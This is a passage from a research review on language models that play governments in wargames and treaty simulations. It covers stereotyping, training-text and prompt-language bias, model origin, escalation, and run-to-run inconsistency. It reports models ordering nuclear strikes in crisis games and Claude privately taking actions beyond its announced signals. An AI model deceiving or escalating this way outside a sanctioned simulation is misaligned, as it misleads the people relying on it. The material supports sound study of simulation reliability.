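where *s* is the score of the text being tested, *s*ₜ is the score of the unnamed government on the topic, and *s*ᵣ is the score of the Chinese government without a topic. A result of 0 means that the answer reads like any government's views on inspections, and 1 means that it reads like a general portrait of China. If the three scores are 0.25, −0.20 and 0.40, for example, exaggeration is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

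Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it played political or marginalised groups, and when the topic was broad and uncontroversial. This is a good reason to ask a model playing the Chinese government about one article of a treaty instead of AI governance in general. But their measure of caricature compares model text only with other model text. The Chinese government's official statements can be formulaic, so a high score might reflect how it really talks in public.

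A newer measure does use human data. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four open models answer surveys as people from different countries. They measured how far each country's answers lay from the average across countries, and compared the result with the same figure for real respondents:

preservation = 100% × (simulated differences between countries ÷ human differences between countries)

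When the prompt gave only the country where the person was born and lived, the simulated differences were 184 to 501 per cent of the real ones. When it added a long profile of the person's beliefs, personality and lifestyle, they fell to 14 to 59 per cent. With a shorter kind of profile, they were 44 to 99 per cent.

Too much detail here made countries nearly indistinguishable, so adding detail does not always correct the exaggeration that a label produces. The researchers drew the long profiles from a general list that took no account of the country, which probably explains much of the flattening. A page about Chinese export policy might make a simulated Beijing more realistic, while a page of generic material about governments might only dilute the role. The measure also ignores the direction of differences between countries, so a simulation that swapped India's and Australia's answers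 could still score 100 per cent.

Language models that simulate people often both stereotype them and make them too alike. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation among simulated people. A large study cited in *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 measures. So five simulated Chinese officials may differ too much from five simulated Americans and too little from one another.

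Models playing Chinese officials may also express an outsider's idea of what those officials think. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes earlier research in which models given a demographic identity tended to reflect outsiders' views of the group more than what its members said about themselves. Training models specifically to play personas may not solve this. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that both training methods tested made different personas more alike.

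### Xi Jinping on demand

When a model plays a named leader, imitating the leader's voice is easier than matching the leader's decisions. A model trained on thousands of a leader's speeches can reproduce the slogans, and a reader who recognises them may trust the decisions that come with them. *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions separately from voice by asking models to predict 2,512 decisions made by characters in 470 books, given the story so far. The models did fairly well, though with substantial room for improvement, and did significantly better when the researchers retrieved the character's relevant memories for them.

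Real leaders should be harder to predict than characters in novels. Novelists often tell readers what a character privately thinks and fears, but most of the text by a head of state in a model's training data is speeches that staff draft for an audience. The training data may also include some of the novels, or at least discussions of how they end.

Companies already sell simulated leaders. Modlin's *Ask Xi Jinping about U.S. Trade* introduces LeaderOracle.ai, an AI model of Xi for analysts in business, finance and national security. In the published example, Modlin asks how Xi will respond to American tariff threats after China's rare-earth export restrictions of October 2025. The answer refers to national rejuvenation and the "principal contradiction" between the two countries, then sorts China's position into strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, as in a consultant's SWOT analysis.

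The answer's promise of "strategic patience and calibrated pressure" would fit almost anything Xi did next. Other forecasts are specific enough to be scored, including tariffs on American farm products and natural gas, and a sharp fall in trade within six months. A record of many such scores would be useful. Modlin offers the product as a research aid, not as a sole source. A single answer chosen for an announcement shows that the practice exists, but it is not evidence that the simulated Xi is accurate.

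### Documents, factions and anonymous states

The case for named roles is that states have fairly stable doctrines, many of which models have learned. China's no-first-use pledge, for example, is relevant to a nuclear crisis, and a game that hid China's identity would lose that information. Arif and colleagues' results also show that giving only a name improves answers. The aim should be to keep what the model has learned about each state while limiting how much stereotypes determine its choices.

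Giving the model specific documents is the most promising remedy. When Arif and colleagues added a true statement of the relevant custom to the country's name, correct free-text answers rose from 58–75 per cent to 93–96 per cent. That statement comes close to giving the model the answer, and no document states how Beijing will respond to a new treaty. The result still suggests that a designer should supply the text of a Chinese export rule or a past position on inspections, and check it carefully, since the same models also followed false statements. Solopova and colleagues attached country profiles and lists of past incidents to their prompt, but they didn't test the prompt without these documents, so it's unclear how much they helped.

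General advice has a weaker and more questionable effect. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations. Giving the model fifty words about the dynamics of escalation lowered the average escalation score by 8 per cent, while telling it to think privately about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57 per cent.

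This may be an improvement for a model that advises a government, but it is more of a warning for anyone simulating a rival, because the designer's wording sets how aggressive the simulated state is, as it did with Hogan and Brennen's hawks and doves.

Splitting the state into several factions could in principle restore some of its internal disagreement, but there is little evidence that it does. Lamparth and colleagues' simulated officials hardly ever disagreed, and Brennan and colleagues' personalised assistants were surprisingly alike. If the designer instead gives each ministry its own aims and documents, they have to decide what each one wants and who wins, which is difficult for China. Any disagreement between the simulated foreign ministry and security service may then be only a result of how the prompt was written.

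Anonymous states are better as a control than as a replacement for named ones. The planner runs two versions of the same treaty game, one with China and one with "Country B", and keeps the facts about chips, companies and military strength identical. Suppose Country B admits inspectors in 60 games out of 100 and China in 20. The name accounts for the difference of 40, but the model could have drawn on either knowledge about China or prejudice. The planner can list the facts the model cited when it played China, check them, and add the true ones to Country B's briefing. If Country B's figure falls to about 20, those facts explain the gap. If it stays near 60, a stereotype is the more likely explanation.

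Replacing a country's name is often not enough to hide its identity. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested masking on a model that judged other models' answers about international conflicts. When the researchers replaced only the names, another model could still identify both countries in about 45 per cent of cases. When they also replaced leaders, capitals and other giveaways, this fell to about 10 per cent. The fuller masking also reduced the share of relevant pairs in which the judge rated answers as favouring the United States, from 79 to 54 per cent, although the researchers can't say whether it removed prejudice or useful context. A model that adjudicates a treaty game could be affected in the same way, so it is worth masking the countries from it as well as from the players.

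A simpler control keeps both players named and changes who proposes a clause. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) uses a similar design for ordinary policies, such as a shared digital customs platform, randomly naming Russia, the United States, the European Union or China as the policy's supporter. In a treaty game, the simulated Washington could receive the same inspection clause from Beijing in half the games and from Brussels in the other half. Some difference would be reasonable, since a proposer's motives matter, but a large one would show that the model was responding mainly to the name.

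Full anonymity is particularly hard in AI scenarios. Only two countries lead the race, and only one of them faces the other's controls on advanced chips, so a model will probably recognise Country B from any briefing detailed enough to be useful. The planner can instead keep the names and swap the facts, so that the United States is short of chips and China has the lead. If the simulated United States then refuses inspectors as often as the simulated China did before the swap, the refusals came mainly from the situation. If China still refuses in much the same words despite its stronger position, the refusals probably came from the name.

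## Western-centred training text, prompt language and the model's origin

If a simulated China refuses inspectors because of its name, the model's picture of China may come from its training text, the language of the prompt, or the developer's choices in post-training, including any that the law requires.

Training text, prompt language and the model's origin could each distort how a model playing Beijing responds to the MIRI draft. Western analysts write a lot in English about how China approaches arms control, and a model that learned mainly from them might have Beijing treat inspectors as spies because those analysts expect it to. A prompt in Chinese might push the same model towards the wording of official statements, which are public positions and may differ from what Beijing would accept. Post-training might leave a Chinese model unwilling to discuss splits in China's leadership, or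 an American one suspicious of anything Beijing proposes.

### Before and after post-training

People usually blame the training text. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) reports that English makes up 46 per cent of the training documents for the Chinese model DeepSeek, and Chinese less than 6 per cent. Those figures seem to describe Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so DeepSeek's actual training data may well contain more Chinese.

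Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to separate the effect of the training text from that of post-training. They compared the base versions of seven small open models, each from a different developer, with the finished chatbots. The base versions had only gone through pre-training. Each of the 79 scenarios describes a clash between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The models were asked which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. The main results come from the 31 scenarios in which the two answers were usually consistent.

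Six of the seven base models ranged from neutral to mildly unfavourable towards China. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from close to even in the base version to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1 in the chatbot. The chatbot favoured China far more strongly against the United States or Japan than against Indonesia. The other three Chinese chatbots ended up near neutral or slightly against China.

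The experiment doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have absorbed a slant that multiple-choice questions don't bring out, in which case post-training may only have taught it to express one. The study also covered only seven developers, too few to be sure of the pattern, and left out DeepSeek. The findings apply most directly to adjudication, because deciding who was justified is closer to the adjudicator's job than to a player's. For example, Qwen as adjudicator might excuse a hidden Chinese cluster that Meta's Llama would condemn.

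*PowerBench* (2026), a larger comparison, tested whether 24 models would refuse requests for help in shifting power from one party to another. The models refused more often when the user or the target came from China or one of its allies. American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction for every type of request, although the researchers had expected the bias to follow the developer's country.

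In *Geopolitical alignment*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini scored identical policies lower when China or Russia supported them than when the United States or the European Union did. DeepSeek mostly didn't when it only had to give a score, but when it also had to justify the score, it sharply marked down the policies with Chinese or Russian support. The models' justifications tended to treat Western support as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of surveillance or geopolitical risk. Asking for a justification seems to have brought out a Western framing in a Chinese model, and designers of simulations usually ask players for their reasons too.

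### Asking in Chinese

In March 2025, Chang and colleagues had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral rate six leaders and several countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy favourably and Putin and Trump unfavourably. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping favourably, scoring him 1.06 points higher than Mistral did, 1.38 higher than GPT-4o and 1.64 higher than Grok.

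But DeepSeek rated Macron above Xi and was slightly negative about Xi's record on human rights. It gave its highest ratings among countries and regions to Taiwan and Japan, which would be unlikely if it simply repeated Beijing's positions. Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek learned some of these views from Western writing.

They then asked DeepSeek and GPT-4o the same questions in simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, and traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in simplified Chinese than in English. GPT-4o's ratings varied with language in much the same way, although it still rated Xi far lower than DeepSeek did. Since an American model showed a similar pattern, Chinese censorship can't be the only cause, and the text available in each language probably contributes.

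Other studies also find that prompt language affects answers, but they differ on the direction of the effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, put the same statements about the war in Ukraine to three models in 112 languages, without assigning the models a nationality. The balance between Russian-leaning and Ukrainian-leaning answers varied by language, in a broadly similar pattern across all three models.

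Results for Chinese are less consistent. Switching from English to Chinese moved five of the seven chatbots Bladon and Bent tested towards China and two away from it, a split that could easily be due to chance. Qwen was one of the two that moved away, perhaps because it already favoured China so strongly in English.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty, and 15 of them took measurably different positions in Chinese and English. DeepSeek scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 1 in English, whereas several Western models did worse in Chinese. The benchmark treats refusals and repetition of Communist Party narratives as faults. In a simulation of the Chinese government, though, repeating the party's narrative may accurately represent what the government would say in public, while a refusal is still useless.

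A planner who translates the role prompt into Chinese should therefore expect different answers, but has little reason to expect better ones. Translation also does not change the framing, so a briefing built around Soviet–American arms control will still be built around it in Chinese. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate their scenarios, so even the Chinese wording came from an American model. Original Chinese documents would probably change the framing more than a translated briefing would.

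### The Greenland game

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* compares models by origin in a game about American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. In each game, six models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada, and none plays China. In each of five rounds, every player chooses one of eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution or making a military threat. The design covers eight models, three languages (English, Danish and Mandarin) and several framings of the crisis, one of which stresses that the United States might really take the island. The researchers completed 3,604 games.

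As well as counting actions, the researchers try to infer what each model behaves as if it wants. It's a bit like working out from someone's purchases how much they care about price and how much about quality. They first assign numbers to each action for what the player gains, how it affects others, and whether it violates a norm or breaks a promise. They then assume that the player scores each action as

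score = *α* × own gain + *β* × reciprocity − *γ* × inequality − *δ* × norm violation − *η* × broken promise

and tends to choose actions with high scores. Reciprocity treats a benefit to another player as good if that player has just been friendly and bad if it has just been hostile. A program then searches for the five weights that make the model's actual choices most likely.

This example uses invented numbers and only two of the five terms. A threat gains the player 0.6 but violates a norm, which counts as 1, while an offer gains 0.2 and violates nothing. If the weights are 2 on gain and 1.9 on norms, the threat scores 2 × 0.6 − 1.9 = −0.7 and the offer scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Under the formula the researchers use, a lead of 1.1 means the player picks the offer about three times in four. The program works backwards from that frequency to the weights. Many pairs of weights would fit this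 one comparison, so the program needs choices among all eight actions to narrow them down.

The table gives the main differences in the English games. The two framing columns show an index that combines escalation, broken promises and norm violations, and the last column shows the inferred weight on norms:

| Model | Developer's country | Neutral framing | Coercion framing | Weight on norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
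| Kimi K2.6 | China | 0.065 | 0.248 | −1.17 |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 0.073 | 0.233 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 0.073 | 0.207 | 1.41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 0.053 | 0.206 | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.2 | United States | 0.089 | 0.213 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.082 | 0.162 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.066 | 0.135 | 1.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 0.061 | 0.077 | 4.64 |

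With the neutral framing, the three Chinese models and the five Western models both averaged 0.070 on the index. With the coercion framing, the average rose by 0.159 for the Chinese models and 0.088 for the Western ones.

The researchers describe the effect of origin as modest but highly significant. The significance comes from counting 77,137 separate actions, but the comparison involves only eight models. Of the 56 possible groups of three models, two have an index that rose at least as sharply, by rank, as the Chinese group's. The pattern is therefore suggestive, since it would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

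The groups also overlap. Mistral's index rose more than DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek's five weights taken together are much closer to Grok's than to those of GLM or Kimi. The researchers also say the exact sizes of the weights are unreliable, and they put more trust in the ranking of the models.

They label their language results exploratory, but when they checked their records, they couldn't confirm that a real model had played any of the 1,043 games in Danish and Mandarin. They classed 843 as the output of a stand-in program and the other 200 as uncertain. The game therefore provides no usable evidence about language.

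The same problem undermines the claim that DeepSeek did best at acquiring Greenland for the United States without coercion. Of the 58 games that ended this way, 49 were in Danish or Mandarin. Even the English sample appears to include 387 games, about 15 per cent, that the researchers didn't class as real.

They also warn that the weights describe a model under a role prompt, not any state. When they write about Denmark's sense of reciprocity, for example, they mean how a model behaves when a prompt tells it to play Denmark. Kimi's negative weight on norms is therefore no evidence about whether Beijing keeps its treaties. A planner could still take from the table that two models that play a government almost identically in calm conditions may react very differently to a threat, so it's worth comparing them under pressure before choosing one.

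Where a crisis is set may matter less than which model is used. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated the same air conflict between unnamed nations in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The region made no detectable difference, but Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5.

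Region had some effect on strikes against infrastructure with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations. Gemini ordered 82 per cent more of these strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations for each model in each region, Drinkall could easily have missed smaller effects. The third model was GPT-4o, so all three were American and the study can't show whether a model's country of origin matters.

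### Should a Chinese model play China?

One possible remedy for Western bias is to have DeepSeek or Qwen play the Chinese government and Claude or GPT play the US government. A Chinese model has probably learned from more untranslated regulations, speeches and expert commentary. Origin also mattered in the nuclear scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, where the Chinese models refused arms control more often for China and most of the American models refused it more often for the United States. That result doesn't show which models are right about China.

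Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, tested whether a Chinese model is better than American ones at predicting what Chinese people think. They gave models the age, gender, education and income of 2,000 real survey respondents in China and asked for each person's answers. On most questions DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and prompting in Chinese didn't consistently help.

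Qwen 2.5's one clear success was on whether rich people deserve better medical care, where it matched 54 per cent of respondents, against DeepSeek's 36 per cent. But Qwen gave the same answer for 99.9 per cent of the low-income respondents, so it had mostly repeated one answer that happened to be common. A simulated Politburo made this way might also be right for a while just by repeating a common answer.

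In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. One survey asked whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They measured how closely each model's pattern of answers resembled each person's, with 1 meaning identical. The models were about 0.30 more similar to Americans than to Chinese people, and that gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Telling a model that it was Chinese, or asking in Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

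The two studies weaken the assumption that a model has a Chinese outlook because a Chinese company built it, but neither is about governments. Beijing's position on inspectors doesn't follow from what the average citizen thinks about divorce, so a model could portray one well and the other badly.

Censorship is a more serious problem. Haslett and colleagues note that the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values. In Qi and colleagues' test, an average of 57 per cent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, were invalid. Qi and colleagues attribute this to long answers that ran out of space and possibly to censorship, especially on questions about China.

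Chang and colleagues found more direct signs of this in DeepSeek's written reasoning. When they asked the model to rate Xi Jinping, its reasoning mentioned "avoiding commentary on domestic policies", and its final answer included "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". They believe this reveals an explicit directive, though a habit learned in post-training could produce the same words.

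They also gave DeepSeek an attitude towards each leader, from hostile to admiring, and asked whether it agreed with false rumours. A more hostile attitude generally made it more likely to accept damaging rumours. For Xi, the attitude made almost no difference, and DeepSeek rejected the rumour of a coup and house arrest regardless. The same thing happened with a rumour about Macron's wife, so censorship may not be the full explanation. Even so, if a planner wants a simulated ministry to argue that the leadership has made a mistake, DeepSeek may not do it, whatever the role prompt says.

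Real Chinese officials are also careful about criticising Xi in public, so a censored model might be quite good at drafting the foreign ministry's first response to the MIRI draft. But the planner also wants to know what Beijing would concede after six months of talks, and that depends on private arguments that no model is likely to have read. A Chinese model would have to guess at them, as an American one does, and it may also have been trained not to state its guesses.

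Matching models to countries also makes it hard to tell differences between the governments from differences between the models. If DeepSeek plays China and Claude plays the United States, any gap could come from the models, as with DeepSeek's unexplained turn towards openness in the company race. The planner should have both models play both countries. Suppose that, as China, DeepSeek refuses inspectors in 60 games out of 100 and Claude in 40. If DeepSeek also refuses in about 20 more games than Claude when they play the United States, it is the more reluctant model. If the gap appears only when they play China, the two models probably portray China differently. The planner can then look up the documents and past decisions that each model cites, and ask a China specialist which would matter to officials in Beijing.

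## Escalation and loss of role in long simulations

Having both models play both countries shows how much of a simulated government's behaviour comes from the model. In a game of many turns, behaviour is also influenced by the rules, which reward some moves more than others, and by the history, which grows until the role prompt is only a small part of what the model reads. If a simulated Chinese government turns hostile or generous by the tenth turn, the cause could be the assigned country, the model, the rules or the length of the game.

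### Eight nations over fourteen days

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models play out two weeks of world politics. The models, all now old, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without post-training. In each game, one model played eight nations, which were named after colours and given simplified versions of real countries' histories and aims. Some accepted the existing world order, while others wanted to change it. Every day, each nation chose up to three actions from a menu of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and could also send messages. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for all of them.

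The researchers gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. They ran ten games for each model with each of three openings. The average scores per nation were:

| Model | Quiet opening | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
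| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The choice of model affected escalation far more than the starting scenario did. GPT-3.5's escalation score was more than three times Claude 2's in every scenario, while starting with an invasion instead of peace raised no model's score by more than about two points. All the models played nations with the same descriptions, so those descriptions can't explain the gap between models.

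This study is only weak evidence that models escalate crises over time, though people often cite it for that claim. All five models escalated significantly at the start, and none calmed down significantly afterwards. Scores ended higher than they began in every set-up, but most of these rises were small enough to be chance. The largest was GPT-3.5's, from 10.2 to 26.0 with the quiet opening. Scores also changed suddenly within individual games, and some of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's rose by more than half in a single day.

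GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions. One of its justifications ended, "We have it! Let's use it." Post-training probably explains much of the difference, though GPT-4-Base was also given a shorter history than the others.

### Nuclear crises with and without deadlines

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* tested newer models in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

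The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has the better nuclear arsenal, and its president is young, Harvard-educated, cautious and afraid of looking weak. State Beta has the larger army, and its premier is cunning, dramatic, unpredictable and comfortable with risk. In every turn, each model goes through three phases:

1. In the reflection phase, it assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
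2. In the forecast phase, it predicts the opponent's next action and says how confident it is.
3. In the decision phase, it announces a public signal and privately chooses an action, which need not match. It also has to explain how the action fits its forecast.

Both sides choose simultaneously from a menu of 30 options that runs from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models see only a description of each option, but the software also gives each one a number. Returning to pre-crisis positions is 0, a tactical nuclear strike is 450, a threat to destroy cities is 850, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

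Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. Leaving out the games between copies, the results almost reversed:

| Model | Open-ended games, won–lost | Deadline games, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. Its typical peak escalation score was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward without using them) in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. In one game about the survival of its regime, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, one turn before the end. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces.

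Payne attributes the reversal to time pressure, and this fits GPT-5.2's reasoning in another game, where it wrote that no turns remained in which to recover. But the crises also differed. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while the deadline games included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. In the briefing for the expected attack, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Payne mentions earlier games in which GPT-5.2 held back in the same first-strike crisis when no deadline applied. Those games would be a much better comparison, but they aren't among the nine open-ended games in the results.

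A treaty game would also have deadlines, such as the end of the notice period in the MIRI draft. If the last turn falls on that date, the model playing China may suddenly breach the treaty because the game is ending, for reasons that have little to do with China. It would be worth running the same game with the final turn hidden.

### Why nobody conceded

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which the models chose 45 times (6.9 per cent of the time).

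Payne suggests that training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules penalized concessions. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decided who won. A side that conceded would therefore end the turn with less territory than if it had returned to its starting positions, whatever the opponent did. No option let a side make its concession conditional on one from the other side.

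The briefings also encouraged escalation. In the alliance crisis, the models read that looking weak would lead allies to defect one after another. In the crisis between a rising and a declining power, they read that backing down would invite challenges around the world. A model that took these statements as facts had no good reason to back down.

In a treaty, each side makes concessions in return for the other's. If a designer borrowed these rules for a game about the MIRI draft, Beijing would lose points for admitting inspectors and gain nothing in return. The talks would almost certainly fail, but because the rules would cause the failure, it wouldn't be evidence of how China would negotiate.

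The rules also produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the menu. Gemini chose all-out war once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme options, and the accident rule raised them to the maximum. Payne reports this, and a critical post on the forum LessWrong used the result in its title, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

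### The leader's profile and the model's style

The rules can't explain why the three models played so differently. In the alliance crisis, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat to destroy cities and ended in 16 turns. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude peaked at 575, a nuclear strike on a military base in the opponent's homeland. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than stating that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

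The last of these games is the best evidence that a model's own style can override its assigned role. One of the two copies played the premier of State Beta, whose profile calls for dramatic gestures and a high tolerance for risk, but its actions showed very little of either. This was a single game, and another run might have gone differently.

The profiles did affect how the models played. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it so often presented its unpredictability as a weapon, but "unpredictable" is the first trait in the premier's profile, and Gemini's phrase "intuitive with bravado" is copied from it. Claude also called its unpredictable reputation useful when it played the premier. Across all their games, the idea of unpredictability as a strategy appeared in 29 per cent of Gemini's turns, 14 per cent of Claude's and none of GPT-5.2's. The idea seems to have come from the profile,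 though how often it was used seems to have depended on the model.

Payne argues that each model kept its style whichever state it played, so the Cold War setting didn't drive the results. But changing sides also changed the army, the arsenal and the briefing about the opponent. A cleaner test would swap only the leaders, giving the cautious president State Beta's forces and the reckless premier State Alpha's. If Claude played both leaders the same way, a planner would have little reason to write detailed profiles for it.

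Observers could easily mistake a model's own style for the strategy of the state it plays. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels they went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. If Claude played Beijing in a treaty game, it might similarly report every small data centre honestly and hide a large one, and an observer could wrongly treat the results as evidence of Chinese deception.

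### Giving one side a goal

League and Dawson ran a wargame between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first the AI players set their own aims and wrote their moves in free text. The crisis never became a war, despite some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

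They conclude that escalation may come more from a game's objectives than from the model. They ran each version only a few times and say this can't settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once. It used free text instead of a menu, and its first two versions assigned no goals. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a model and one scenario, covering all four combinations of menu or free text and assigned or self-chosen goals. That would cost little, and a planner could run the same four versions of a treaty game.

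Panda and Reddie blame the training text instead. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer people have written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. The peaceful games suggest that the training text isn't the whole explanation, since it was the same before and after Red received its goal. But both explanations could be partly right, because the goal may determine whether a model tries to win and the training text may shape what it treats as winning. If the training text had included more about arbitration and face-saving compromises, Red might have pursued the same goal by other means.

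Other simulations are consistent with the idea that a game's design strongly affects its outcome. The cautious characters in the stories replayed by Zhang and colleagues, for example, had no score to maximise. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations that mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or coercive bargaining. All of Payne's games, by contrast, had a winner, because the software compared territory at the end if nobody had won outright.

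Some moves may come from the historical record rather than from the model's goal or role. In a set of Napoleonic games, League and Dawson found that France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game world, apparently because the model was reciting history. A simulated Beijing could similarly repeat a famous walkout from past arms talks when the scenario seems to call for one, even if everything in the game favors staying.

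### How far small changes go

Elbaum and Panter rebuilt the eight-nation game with Mistral-7B to see whether a user without technical skill could reduce escalation. Besides testing the prompts about escalation described earlier, they changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score by 48 per cent. A prompt to plan for unwanted reactions from adversaries cut the score by 28 per cent, about half as much as the prompt to think about de-escalation did.

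A language model's temperature setting has no counterpart in a real state, so a planner who finds a calm simulated Beijing in one study and a hostile one in another should check whether both studies used the same temperature before looking for a political explanation.

The treatments lowered escalation scores but did less to stop them from rising during the game. With the de-escalation prompt, the score averaged 2.8 over the whole game but reached 6.5 on the last day. At the lowest temperature, the figures were 3.3 and 6.7. Scores may have kept rising because each hostile act entered the shared history and gave the other nations a reason to respond. The evidence covers one small model, one opening and ten games per treatment, so the exact percentages are not reliable.

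### The same crisis, twenty times

A change from one turn to the next may also be plain randomness. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a version of the Taiwan Strait crisis that Lamparth and colleagues had used. They asked each model for advice to the president in free text, collected 20 answers to the identical prompt, and compared every answer with every other:

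inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity) over all 190 pairs

The similarity score comes from a program that compares meaning more than wording. To help interpret the scores, the researchers altered some ordinary texts. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences produced 0.17, and changing the meaning produced 0.37. They treated values of 0.25 or higher as a sign of real differences in content.

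All five models exceeded that level. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. In the first, the model withdrew a damaged destroyer for repairs and sent no more troops for the time being. In the second, it spent $200 million on faster delivery of automated defences and let crews use flares and sound cannons against the Chinese militia. In both, it also turned to the United Nations and proposed talks with China. The score can therefore be high even when two answers are broadly similar, though a difference such as whether the destroyer stayed would still matter to a planner.

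Setting the temperature to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency, but the answers still differed in more than wording. At a temperature of 0, where a model should always give its most likely answer, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning still changed the substance of the answers. Hiding the countries' names made no significant difference for most of the models. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

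The answers became more alike after the researchers added an incident and asked for a response to it, probably because fewer responses made sense. Treaty games could reduce accidental variety in the same way by asking specific questions, such as "Does Beijing admit the inspectors to this site by Friday?" instead of "What does Beijing do next?"

Early differences can also grow in a long game. If the destroyer leaves in one run and stays in another, the second turn starts from two different situations, and by the tenth turn the runs may have little in common. A single run in which Beijing softens is therefore weak evidence. The planner needs to know how often Beijing softens across many runs, and how much the answers vary before the game starts.

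*PICon* (2026) measured that starting variation for chatbots with assigned personas. The researchers asked each persona basic questions, then repeated them in a new session with no conversation history. Consistency between sessions averaged 0.92 for the DeepPersona system, 0.55 for the commercial service Character.ai, and 0.31 for the Consistent LLM system. Because no history had built up, a low score can't be the result of role drift and shows that the role was unstable from the beginning.

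### How a role fades

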